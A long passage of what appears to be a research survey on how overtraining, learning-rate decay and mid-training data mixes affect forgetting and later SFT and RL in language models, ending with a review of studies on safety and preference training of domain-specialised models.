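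A developer can fine-tune the later checkpoint at a lower learning rate, but whether this works depends on how low the rate can go while the model still learns the new task. If the best rate falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, the new skill and the old abilities can both keep improving. If it falls slowly, the new skill may improve while general ability declines, and if it doesn't fall at all, both can decline. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-million-parameter model on six tasks, tuning the learning rate for each. As pretraining got longer, perplexity on web text eventually got worse for four of the tasks, a sign of forgetting, while performance on the new task itself got worse for two.

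### Why a mismatch between tasks makes it worse

The theoretical part of the study uses a network with two linear layers, which learns to reproduce a matrix. The matrix has a series of independent features with strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$ (its singular values), and earlier work had shown that such a network learns them roughly one at a time, strongest first. Suppose noise of variance $\gamma^2$ hits every weight of a network with d inputs and d outputs. Learning feature n then changes the loss after the noise by at least

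$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Learning the feature removes an error of $\sigma_n^2$, but it also lets noise do harm in a new direction, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the loss. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, then in the idealised case learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, while learning a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The network learns the weak features last, so longer training eventually makes the disturbed network worse.

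For fine-tuning, the theory replaces the noise with a second task that uses the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature from its old strength, $\sigma^{\text{pre}}$, to its new one, $\sigma^{\text{ft}}$. This leaves an error of $(\sigma^{\text{ft}} - \sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$ on the old task, which is zero if the strengths match. A feature the network never learned stays at zero, with an error of $(\sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$. The extra pretraining therefore does net harm when a feature's new strength is more than twice its old one. For example, if the old strength is 1 and the new one is 3, the error on the old task is 4 if the network had learned the feature and 1 if it had not.

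A penalty for moving away from the original weights reduces the damage to the old task but limits learning on the new one. In the same example, giving the penalty the same weight as the new task's error stops the feature at a strength of 2. The old task's error is then no higher than if the network had never learned the feature, but the new task has an error of 1 instead of 0. Springer and colleagues prove that, without such a penalty, overtraining is inevitable if the mismatch is large enough across all the later features.

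The proof relies on unlearned features not being damaged, and it covers a two-layer linear network, which is much simpler than a language model. It shows how the effect can arise but doesn't predict at how many tokens. It also suggests that mid-training on text similar to the later tasks could reduce the damage by narrowing the mismatch.

### What learning-rate decay does

Researchers describe the fragility of a model in terms of sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises around its current weights. For a small change Δ to a well-trained model, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in pretraining loss as

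$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,$$

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. If the curvature doubles, the same change does twice the damage, and fine-tuning has to move the weights 29% less to forget the same amount. The formula is only a guide for larger changes. Springer and colleagues found real losses well above it, while Watts and colleagues found that it usually predicted too much forgetting.

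Lowering the learning rate lets a model settle in sharper valleys of the loss. In plain gradient descent, each step in a valley of curvature λ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$, where η is the learning rate. If ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than before, so the model leaves the valley. The model therefore can't settle in valleys with a curvature above 2/η, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises that limit tenfold. Language models train with AdamW on random batches, so this exact limit may not hold for them.

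*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) looked for this in real models by adding a little noise to their weights and measuring how much their predictions changed. Two of the five models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), were pretrained at a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run and fell at the end. By this measure, their sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed learning rate, forgetting also jumped at the point in pretraining where the decay began.

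They conclude that learning-rate decay drives overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone, though they accept that the evidence is correlational. The number of tokens still seems to matter when the type of schedule is fixed. In the first study, the learning rate decayed to zero for all the small models, and those trained longer were more fragile. Watts and colleagues saw the same in 60-million-parameter models trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens. The two findings may be compatible, since a longer run with a gradual decay also spends more steps at low learning rates.

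The learning rate has the opposite effect during fine-tuning, where low rates protect the model. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. Early in fine-tuning, doubling the step size about doubled the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubled the reduction in loss, so reaching a given loss in larger steps changed the representations more. Because the comparison uses training loss, it doesn't show which rate gives the best assistant.

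### Leaving out the decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested decay directly. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same data with and without it, mid-trained them on the mix made for OLMo 2, and then applied SFT with a separately tuned learning rate for each model. The table gives average benchmark scores relative to the best schedule that included any decay:

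| Rate in pretraining | Rate in mid-training | 1B before SFT | 1B after SFT | 8B before SFT | 8B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | −0.1 | +0.8 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Constant | Falls to zero | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Falls to 10% at the end | Constant | −1.5 | −0.5 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Falls to 10% at the end | Falls to zero | −1.7 | −1.3 | −5.6 | −1.1 |

The schedule in the second row resembles the stable-then-decay recipe that OctoThinker used. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 2.1 points higher than a constant learning rate before SFT and 2.5 points lower afterwards. In every setting tested, including a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the constant rate scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher after SFT. Models trained with decay were about two to three times as sharp as those trained at a constant rate.

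This is better causal evidence than the timing in SmolLM3, because only the schedule differed. The gains are modest, though. Only two of the seven benchmarks used after SFT had also been used before it, so part of the reversal could come from the choice of tests rather than from forgetting.

A milder option is to shorten the learning-rate decay. In a 60-million-parameter model, Watts and colleagues found that decaying over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance between learning new code and remembering old text. A higher peak learning rate also helped, even where it made the base model worse.

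### Changing the optimiser during mid-training

Watts and colleagues also tried to make models less sharp with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 with the usual AdamW optimiser and by 0.1 with SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss.

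SAM roughly doubles the compute per step, so they tested it in mid-training alone. They took OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and mid-trained it on 50 billion more, once with the standard recipe and once with SAM. At that scale, doubling the cost of mid-training adds only about 1% to the total. Both versions had the same falling learning rate. The SAM version was slightly worse as a base model, at 42.9 against 43.2 on a set of benchmarks, but it forgot less in later fine-tuning:

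| Fine-tuning data | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | none |

The paper reports a benefit on all four data sets in one passage but lists MusicPile as an exception in its conclusion. SAM also made the loss from storing the weights in 4 bits 40% smaller, which fits the idea that the model had become less sensitive to changes of any kind.

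This result is the most useful one here for planning mid-training. Mid-training adds few tokens, less than 2% of pretraining in Olmo 3, so the extra length is unlikely to do much harm. The learning-rate decay is more likely to cause problems, and SAM reduced forgetting with the decay still in place. Leaving out the decay loses some of the improvement that developers expect from saving their best data for the end.

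Other remedies apply after mid-training. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned the OLMo-1B checkpoints on a weighted sum of the pretraining and fine-tuning losses, steadily shifting the weight from the first to the second. This gradual switch reduced the harm from overtraining on both Anthropic-HH and TULU, so the abrupt change of data causes part of that harm. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing old data into fine-tuning, or introducing the target data earlier, also reduced forgetting significantly. Mid-training mixes that combine general text with examples of the later tasks do something similar.

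### What happens under RL

All the tests of overtraining in language models described so far used SFT. Springer and colleagues left RL to future work, and Watts and colleagues list both RL and preference training as open questions. There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect with RL, because it trains on the model's own answers and moved the weights very little in the IBM experiments. By the curvature formula, a stage that moves the weights a tenth as far does a hundredth of the damage at the same sharpness.

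*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* supports this expectation. In checkpoints of the same 1-billion-parameter model, SFT on mathematics lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it essentially unchanged. But these models had seen at most 50 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,500 when OLMo-1B's problems began, so the results don't show that RL is safe for a sharp, overtrained model.

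Whether overtraining makes a model learn less from RL is a separate question. The closest test is the mathematics experiment by Shen and colleagues, who gave each of their 14 checkpoints its own final learning-rate decay on 5 billion tokens, which largely removes the difference in learning rate that complicates the OLMo-1B result. Longer pretraining made RL more effective, the opposite of what a loss of plasticity would cause. In chess, too, the better-pretrained checkpoints of each model size still performed better after SFT. But the longest run on text reached only 200 tokens per parameter, and its tests covered only mathematics, so they could not detect losses on other tasks.

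The OctoThinker experiments provide some indirect evidence at a higher ratio of tokens to parameters. Llama-3.2-3B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter before mid-training, yet RL worked well on it afterwards, even though the learning rate had decayed to a tenth of its earlier value. Overtraining and decay therefore don't prevent RL from working. They may still reduce what it achieves, but nobody tested this by running the same RL on a Llama model with less pretraining or without the decay.

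A small gain from RL wouldn't prove a loss of plasticity, since Zhang and colleagues found that RL helped less when models were already better trained. A fair test would be to mid-train two copies of a heavily pretrained model on the same data, one at a constant learning rate and one with decay. Researchers would then train both copies with RL on problems they solve equally often, and measure the improvement on new problems and the loss on unrelated tasks.

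Outside language models, Patil and colleagues found that the switch to RL can cause problems. They trained agents for simulated robots and mazes on recorded data, then continued training them by trial and error. Moving gradually from the first objective to the second gave the best overall score. Agents without earlier training scored zero in one maze, but in another task, methods that stayed close to poor recorded data held the agent back. These agents are small networks with a different kind of earlier training, so the result mainly suggests that a gradual switch is worth trying in language models.

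Even if RL itself does little damage, a model may already be damaged when RL begins. Many reasoning models go through SFT first, and overtraining at that stage can reduce their general ability. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) reports an extreme case in which next-token training did harm that RL did not undo. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, fell from 51.2 to 10.7 after further next-token training. RL on 256 problems then raised its score only to 13.0, while the undamaged model went from 51.2 to 52.7. The damaged model gained slightly more, so it could still learn from RL, but such a short run recovered little of the loss. The switch away from reasoning traces after the model had learned to use them probably caused the drop, rather than the length of its pretraining.

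## Separate and mixed stages, and when mid-training over-specialises a model

In almost every pipeline so far, mid-training stopped before RL started. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues instead mixed mid-training data into the end of pretraining and again into RL, then compared the results with models trained in separate stages. The comparison helps distinguish two harms that a narrow data mix can cause, making a model forget what it knew and leaving it less able to learn from later training.

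### RL as training on correct answers

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, connects RL to ordinary next-token training with a small change to the objective. Their method, MaxRL, maximises log p(x) for each problem x instead of the pass rate p(x) itself. The pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of all correct answers, so

$$\nabla\log p(x)=\frac{1}{p(x)}\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\ \text{correct}\big].$$

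The last expression is the update from ordinary next-token training on the model's own correct answers. RL then amounts to sampling answers, keeping the correct ones, training on them like any other text, and repeating with the updated model.

MaxRL weights each correct answer by one over the pass rate among the answers sampled for that problem, and gives wrong answers no weight. With 16 answers per problem, each correct answer counts four times on a problem with four correct answers and 16 times on a problem with only one, so both problems get the same total weight. Under REINFORCE, an older algorithm, every correct answer counts once, so the harder problem gets a quarter of the weight of the easier one.

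The logarithm also brings coverage into the objective, because

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, while MaxRL with 16 samples per problem keeps the first 16. MaxRL therefore weights a problem $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ times as heavily as ordinary RL does, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it. This factor is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 15 for one it solves 1% of the time. The model still learns nothing from a problem when all 16 answers are wrong.

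Song and colleagues use this to put all training data under one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i w_i\,\log\pi(z_i\mid z_{<i})$$

Here $z_i$ is a token, $w_i$ is its weight and $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch, excluding prompts. Tokens from existing text have a weight of 1, and tokens from RL answers have the MaxRL weight. The balance between mid-training and RL then depends on how many tokens each supplies, with no separate coefficient to tune. This is convenient but not clearly better, since models often did better on one of the main tests when the two losses were averaged separately and added with a fixed coefficient. The case for mixing therefore doesn't depend on the shared loss. Most of the earlier studies used GRPO, which also lowers the probability of wrong answers, and these experiments did not test mixing with GRPO.

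### More mid-training, worse results after RL

The first experiment trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens of mostly web text. The task was a logic puzzle that lists some people, the occupied floors of a tower, everyone's best friend and a set of clues. The model has to work out who lives on which floor.

The mid-training data was 510 million tokens of program-generated worked solutions to puzzles with 6 to 9 people. The puzzles' clues included references such as "Ava's best friend" and "the person on the second-highest floor", but left out certain combinations, such as "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". RL then introduced those combinations. One set of RL runs used puzzles with 8 or 9 people. Another added puzzles with 10 or 11, and its models were also tested on puzzles with 12, a size they had never trained on.

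With separate stages, the model finished pretraining, made one, two or four passes over the worked solutions, and then went through RL. These are the accuracies at the higher of two mid-training learning rates:

| Passes | Familiar clues, before RL | New combinations, before RL | New combinations, after RL | 10–11 people, after RL | 12 people, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8 | 1.2 | 21.8 | 16.1 | 6.6 |
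| 2 | 87.0 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 16.9 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 |

Going from two passes to four raised both scores before RL but lowered the scores after RL by more than 9 points on the smaller puzzles and 5 on the larger ones. The extra training made the model better at what the solutions demonstrated but worse at learning during RL.

The best number of passes is less certain than it looks in the table. At a quarter of the learning rate, four passes gave the best result on the smaller puzzles (18.8%) and the worst on those with 10 or 11 people (7.0%). Each figure is also an average of only two RL runs. Too much mid-training can clearly hurt, but the point at which it starts to hurt depends on the learning rate and the task.

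Scores before RL were again a poor predictor of scores after it. Before RL, the model with a single pass at the lower learning rate had the highest accuracy on new combinations of all the models (2.1%) and the highest pass@16 (16.0%). After RL, it had the lowest accuracy of the six staged models, at 12.2%.

The mixed runs added the same worked solutions to the last fifth of pretraining, where they made up 3% to 33% of the tokens. Most runs then added a few more to every batch of RL answers. Before RL, the best mixed model solved 52% of the puzzles with familiar clues and 1.3% of those with new combinations. The best staged model after RL was the one trained with two passes at the higher learning rate, and it had scored 87% and 1.9% before RL. After RL, the best mixed models overtook it on all three puzzle sizes. The strongest were trained on the solutions about two or four times during pretraining,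 so repetition that hurt models in a separate stage did not hurt them in a mix.

The winning models came from at least 25 mixed configurations, compared with six staged ones, so the mixed approach had more chances of a lucky high score. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the outcome, because results generally improved as the share of worked solutions in pretraining rose. A bigger limitation is that the separate stage contained only puzzle solutions. Olmo 3 and PRISM both included general text in mid-training, and including some in the separate stage would have made the comparison fairer.

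### What the puzzle models forgot

That missing general text had drastic effects. Song and colleagues measured each model's loss on held-out pretraining text, and its average score on five general benchmarks, before RL:

| Model | Loss on pretraining text | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2.54 | 42.4 |
| Mixed, all five versions | 2.54 | 41.9 to 42.4 |
| Staged, least forgetting | 4.14 | 38.5 |
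| Staged, best after RL | 12.36 | 35.1 |

Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. The staged model that did best after RL was therefore worse than uniform guessing at predicting ordinary text. It also scored at about chance on four of the five benchmarks, so it could do little besides solve puzzles.

Mixing prevented this almost completely. RL still caused some forgetting afterwards. Adding a little pretraining text to the RL batches reduced that forgetting, but in most cases it also lowered accuracy on the puzzles.

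### Where separate stages were cheaper

Adding worked solutions to pretraining and RL takes compute, so the mixed models' higher final scores don't show which approach is more efficient. Song and colleagues counted the compute for pretraining, mid-training, sampling the RL answers and training on them. For puzzles with 8 to 11 people, separate stages gave the best accuracy at intermediate compute budgets, while mixing was best at the smallest and largest. With 12 people, mixing gave the best accuracy at almost every budget.

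The likely reason is that a separate stage teaches the familiar clues faster, so RL has more early successes. Imitation had a similar advantage in the synthetic arithmetic study when budgets were small. The paper is inconsistent about coverage. One sentence in the main text reports better coverage with separate stages, but the appendix reports better coverage with mixing at both small and large budgets.

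### Mixing mid-training data into mathematical RL

The second experiment used more realistic data and a larger model (0.76 billion parameters). Song and colleagues pretrained it on 355 billion tokens and mid-trained it on 18 billion from Olmo 3's mix, in the usual separate stages. They then ran 12,000 updates of RL on about 12,000 mathematics problems. In the mixed runs, 0.1% to 5% of the tokens in each update came from a further 240 million tokens with the same composition as the mid-training mix. The staged model trained on those 240 million tokens first, and then did RL alone.

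The mathematics score below averages MATH500 and GSM8K, and the coding score averages HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems. SciQ is a set of science questions. The last column gives the change in loss on held-out mid-training text.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | SciQ | MMLU | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2 | 16.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 | – |
| Separate stages | 24.2 | 20.6 | 53.0 | 37.5 | +0.047 |
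| RL, nothing mixed in | 24.8 | 20.3 | 50.2 | 37.1 | +0.074 |
| RL with 0.5% | 24.3 | 16.5 | 62.0 | 40.0 | −0.087 |
| RL with 1% | 23.9 | 15.5 | 66.1 | 40.5 | −0.108 |
| RL with 2% | 24.0 | 15.4 | 67.0 | 40.7 | −0.127 |
| RL with 5% | 23.9 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 40.8 | −0.147 |

Mixing a small amount of earlier data into RL made the model improve further on the mid-training text instead of forgetting it, and lowered its mathematics score by less than a point. The amount of data can't explain this, because even if every RL answer had reached its limit of 1,024 tokens, the 2% run would have used only about 130 million tokens of the extra text, roughly half of what the staged model saw. The difference came from seeing the text during RL instead of before it. The rise in SciQ scores may partly reflect answer format, because the grader accepted only a correct label at the start of a short reply. The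 smaller rise in MMLU is better evidence of retained knowledge, because that test compared the probabilities of the answer choices.

RL on mathematics alone raised the coding score by about 4 points, but mixing in text removed that gain, even though a quarter of the text came from code sources. Coverage, the share of coding problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts, did not fall. It was 45.2% with 5% mixed in and 44.6% with none. The mixed models could still solve as many problems, but less reliably, perhaps because learning to continue all kinds of documents works against RL's tendency to concentrate probability on a few answers.

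A schedule that started the share at 2% and lowered it to zero by the midpoint of RL recovered part of the lost performance. Its average share was the same as with a constant 0.5%. It raised coding from 16.5 to 18.9 and SciQ from 62.0 to 64.3, while keeping about three quarters of the improvement in held-out loss.

A more common way to limit forgetting is a KL penalty, which increases the loss as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy. Song and colleagues tried three strengths. Stronger penalties reduced the damage to held-out loss, but the strongest also cut mathematical accuracy and coverage substantially. All five mixtures, from 0.2% to 5%, beat every penalty on MMLU. The weaker penalties were better for coding accuracy. Mixed-in text lets the model keep learning, whereas a penalty can at most keep it close to the frozen copy.

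### A second round of RL

In the most direct test of plasticity, Song and colleagues then took the staged model and four of the mixed models after mathematical RL and trained them on 20,000 Python problems. Each model received 4,000 updates, with no mid-training data.

| Earlier training | HumanEval+, start → end | MBPP+, start → end | HumanEval+ pass@16, end | MBPP+ pass@16, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
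| Separate stages | 15.5 → 22.9 | 25.7 → 29.8 | 45.1 | 52.1 |
| Mixed, 0.5% | 12.0 → 23.7 | 21.1 → 30.3 | 43.9 | 52.9 |
| Mixed, 1% | 11.7 → 23.7 | 19.3 → 29.9 | 45.1 | 54.8 |
| Mixed, 2% | 11.6 → 24.1 | 19.2 → 31.8 | 44.5 | 56.9 |
| Mixed, 5% | 10.9 → 25.0 | 21.0 → 32.7 | 47.0 | 58.5 |

The final ranking on HumanEval+ was the exact reverse of the initial ranking. The 5% model rose from last to first, and it also had the best final score on the other three measures. It was the best starting point for learning to code, even though its poor coding after mathematical RL would have looked like damage.

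The differences are small. The 5% model's lead over the staged one is about 3 of the 164 problems on HumanEval+ and 11 of the 378 on MBPP+. The comparison also left out the model that had RL with nothing mixed in. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the lead came from the data, because the mixed runs also used different training software, which often trained the models on slightly outdated answers. However, a further test on non-mathematical questions in fields such as physics and history supports the result. The 2% and 5% models again started below the staged model in accuracy and finished above it.

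### Mid-training as a bridge

If mixing works by making the change of data less abrupt, the content of the mix should matter as well as its timing. Liu and colleagues, whose definition of mid-training requires some general data, tested this on models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Each trained on 128 billion tokens of web text, with one of five specialised sets mixed into the later part. They then fine-tuned each model on a small data set. These are the losses of the 1-billion-parameter model on held-out examples of each target, where lower is better:

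| Fine-tuning target | Web text only | With 20% code | With 12% mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 2.174 | 1.888 | 2.175 |
| GSM8K | 0.942 | 0.927 | 0.851 |
| LIMA (general instructions) | 3.316 | 3.315 | 3.310 |
| SciQ | 1.858 | 1.873 | 1.876 |

Each mix helped mainly with its own subject, and both made SciQ slightly worse. The other three sets (instructions, general knowledge and higher-quality web pages) changed almost nothing at this size. The instruction set made up only 5% of its mix, so this result is weak evidence against instruction data. The benefit was largest when the mix's token frequencies were much closer to the target's than web text's were. For the smallest models, this closeness had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement.

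Liu and colleagues explain the effect on forgetting with an upper bound. If fine-tuning takes steps of size η from starting weights $\theta_0$, then

$$\text{forgetting}\;\le\;-\eta\sum_k\langle\nabla J_P,\nabla J_T\rangle\;+\;L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^{\star}\big).$$

$J_P$ is the loss on pretraining text, $J_T$ is the loss on the target, $J_T^{\star}$ is the lowest possible value of $J_T$, and $L_P$ is a limit on how sharply $J_P$ curves. The first term grows when the two tasks pull the weights in opposite directions. The second is smaller when the model starts closer to the target, and a suitable mid-training mix reduces it. Lowering the upper bound doesn't guarantee less forgetting. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the loss on web text was 3.13 for the model with no mid-training, but it was lower with the mathematics mix (3.02) and higher with the code mix (3.16).

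Mixing also did better than switching entirely to specialised data. At 160 million parameters, the model with 20% code in its mix reached a loss of 2.13 on Python, compared with 2.22 for the one switched entirely to code. After fine-tuning, the code-only model was also worse on web text than the model with no mid-training. The code-only model had seen about twice as much code as the mixed model, but all of it late, so the experiment changed both the timing and the mix.

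To study timing separately, Liu and colleagues started the code mix at different points and varied its share from 10% to 80%. An 80% share gave the best result when the mix started after 12 billion tokens, but did much worse than a 10% share when it started after 105 billion. They suggest that the model had passed a window of plasticity. Learning-rate decay, which contributed to the fragility of overtrained models, could also explain this. On their schedule, the learning rate had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens, so late data had less influence regardless of the model's plasticity.

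It is harder to say how much general text to keep. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found that general text can improve results even on the specialised target. In models with 150 million parameters, mixing it into mid-training helped as much as having up to twice the target data. Qi and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, fine-tuned it, and measured accuracy on a cleaned version of GSM8K. Accuracy was 19.3% with mathematics alone, 16.2% when web text replaced 1.6 billion of the tokens, 21.0% when it replaced 8 billion, and 15.2% when it replaced 16 billion. They recommend about 5% web text, although their best mix had 16% and the one with 3% did worse than mathematics alone. This uneven pattern may be mostly noise.

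### Telling over-specialisation from forgetting

A lower score on an old task is evidence of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) measures forgetting as a drop on unrelated benchmarks after the model learns something new. The drops in PRISM on HellaSwag and long documents are also evidence of forgetting, though a short period of further training restored much of the long-document performance. Learning new tasks doesn't have to cause forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting, and eliminated forgetting by mixing in text that the model had generated itself.

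A loss of plasticity needs a different test. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models on several languages and then measured how well they learned Vietnamese, which the earlier training had left out. With enough training, models of every size from 5 million to 314 million parameters became worse at learning Vietnamese, though the decline came later in larger models. This happened even when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout, so avoiding abrupt changes in the data does not guarantee plasticity.

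In the puzzle experiment, the staged model that learned most from RL reached 24.5%, even though it had forgotten almost everything else. The staged model that had forgotten least reached only 12.2%. Loss on general text would therefore have been a misleading test of how ready a model was for RL on puzzles.

A small gain from RL is harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues found that RL added less after many passes of SFT over the same examples. The models' mathematics scores had already levelled off, so a ceiling could explain the smaller gain. Scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked after two to four passes and then fell, which fits over-specialisation better but could also be forgetting.

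The evidence of over-specialisation is stronger when the more specialised model ends up behind after RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that more passes of SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score before RL but lowered its score afterwards. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained an agent to navigate screens, ran RL after one to five passes of SFT. The model with one pass earned less reward at first but eventually reached the highest. Both studies varied SFT rather than mid-training, so the four-pass puzzle model remains the closest example from mid-training.

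Kang and colleagues also looked for warning signs that a developer could check before running RL. They found that the loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rises as a model overfits, and pass@k at a large k both worked better than accuracy. Neither is certain to work for mid-training. In the puzzle experiment, the model with the best pass@16 before RL had the worst pass@16 of the staged models afterwards, though a larger k might have been more informative.

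A poor result after RL can also come from RL itself. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual problems during GRPO and found that models lost the ability to solve some problems they had solved earlier in the run. Replaying earlier successes preserved more coverage at large k. Before blaming the mid-training mix, a researcher should therefore check whether the model could solve the failed problems earlier in the RL run.

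The clearest evidence of over-specialisation would be a narrowly mid-trained model that still performs worse than a broadly mid-trained copy after both receive the same later training on new material. The second round of RL on coding came closest to providing this evidence, but it varied the data mixed into RL instead of the mid-training mix. A drop in HellaSwag score would not be enough to show over-specialisation, because the model might relearn the skill within a few hundred steps.

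## Safety and preference training on specialised models

Almost all the experiments so far rewarded correct answers in mathematics, code or puzzles. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to answer in ways people prefer, usually after mid-training. Specialised mid-training could make this harder. The model might need more examples to become safe, its safety might break down more easily, or it might lose more capability during this training.

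There is direct evidence that safety training can greatly reduce a reasoning model's capability, and that training on mathematics or code can undo safety a model already had. The claim that specialised mid-training makes either problem worse is still mostly inferred from the experiments on mathematics and code. A direct test would specialise one copy of a base model, leave another copy alone, and give both the same safety training. Researchers have apparently run only parts of this experiment.

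### Preference training on medical and financial models

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) comes closest to the direct test. It applied the same preference training to two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with continued training on medical text and the other on financial text. The preference training made three passes over 7,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. One set of runs used DPO and another used ORPO, a similar method that needs no frozen copy of the original model. All these runs used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

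The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated safe. The attack prompts come from people trying to provoke harmful answers, and BeaverTails is a larger set of safety questions. Knowledge is the average score on five tests in the model's field.

| Version | Medical: attacks | Medical: BeaverTails | Medical: knowledge | Financial: attacks | Financial: BeaverTails | Financial: knowledge |
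|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 22.6 | 70.9 | 51.6 | 22.6 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialised | 29.7 | 67.8 | 61.4 | 53.0 | 79.7 | 74.5 |
| Specialised, then DPO | 39.6 | 68.5 | 59.5 | 35.1 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Specialised, then ORPO | 45.8 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 49.6 | 83.7 | 74.1 |
| Specialised, merged with Meta's assistant | 98.3 | 99.7 | 61.3 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 74.1 |
| Meta's assistant | 98.8 | 99.3 | 58.1 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 70.8 |

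Preference training with DPO made the medical model slightly safer but the financial model less safe, and both lost some knowledge. Nobody trained the original Llama-3-8B on the same 7,000 comparisons, so specialisation may not have caused these results. The training recipe clearly affected them. When ORPO updated all the medical model's weights instead of using LoRA, the model's BeaverTails score rose from 81.5 to 89.6, but its medical knowledge fell by 1.2 points. Training with LoRA on comparisons from Safe-RLHF, which has more informative answers to unsafe prompts, raised the score to 86.1 with no loss of knowledge.

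Specialisation had not clearly made the models less safe to begin with. Both answered the attack prompts safely more often than the original base model. They look dangerous compared with Meta's assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly because Meta had given that model extensive safety training. Safety scores for models without such training are also hard to interpret, since an incoherent answer can count as safe.

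The merged model is the most informative result. The method takes the difference between the weights of Meta's assistant and those of the base model, and adds it to the specialised model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{specialised}} + (\theta_{\text{assistant}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The merged models were as safe as Meta's assistant and kept almost all their specialised knowledge. Meta's safety training still worked when added after the medical and financial training. This is good evidence, at least for these two models, against the strong claim that specialised models resist alignment.

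With 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, merging made the coding specialist safer with little loss of coding ability, but made the mathematics specialist worse at both safety and mathematics. The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes. Merging differs from training, though, so a mathematics model that merges badly might still learn safety normally from examples.

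### How many safety examples a specialised model needs

Some specialised models comply with most harmful requests because nobody trained them to refuse. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested two public models whose developers had continued pretraining them on telecommunications documents, then taught them to follow instructions using data without explicit safety examples. Both models gave harmful answers to about three quarters of the prompts in DirectHarm, a safety test. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of safety examples in the instruction data.

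Djuhera and colleagues added only 2,500 safety examples to one more pass over the instruction data. They report that this and two other methods restored safety without harming performance on telecommunications questions. They got a similar result with an assistant that was already safe. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on a large set of telecommunications questions raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.0% to 36.7%. When the data included 2,500 safety examples, about 0.5% of the total, the rate was 8.5%, and accuracy on those questions was unchanged at 38.7%.

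*SoSBench* (2025) tested six models specialised in scientific fields and found that later safety training was often insufficient. It suggests that continued training eroded earlier safety in some models and that others received too little safety data, but it did not test either explanation.

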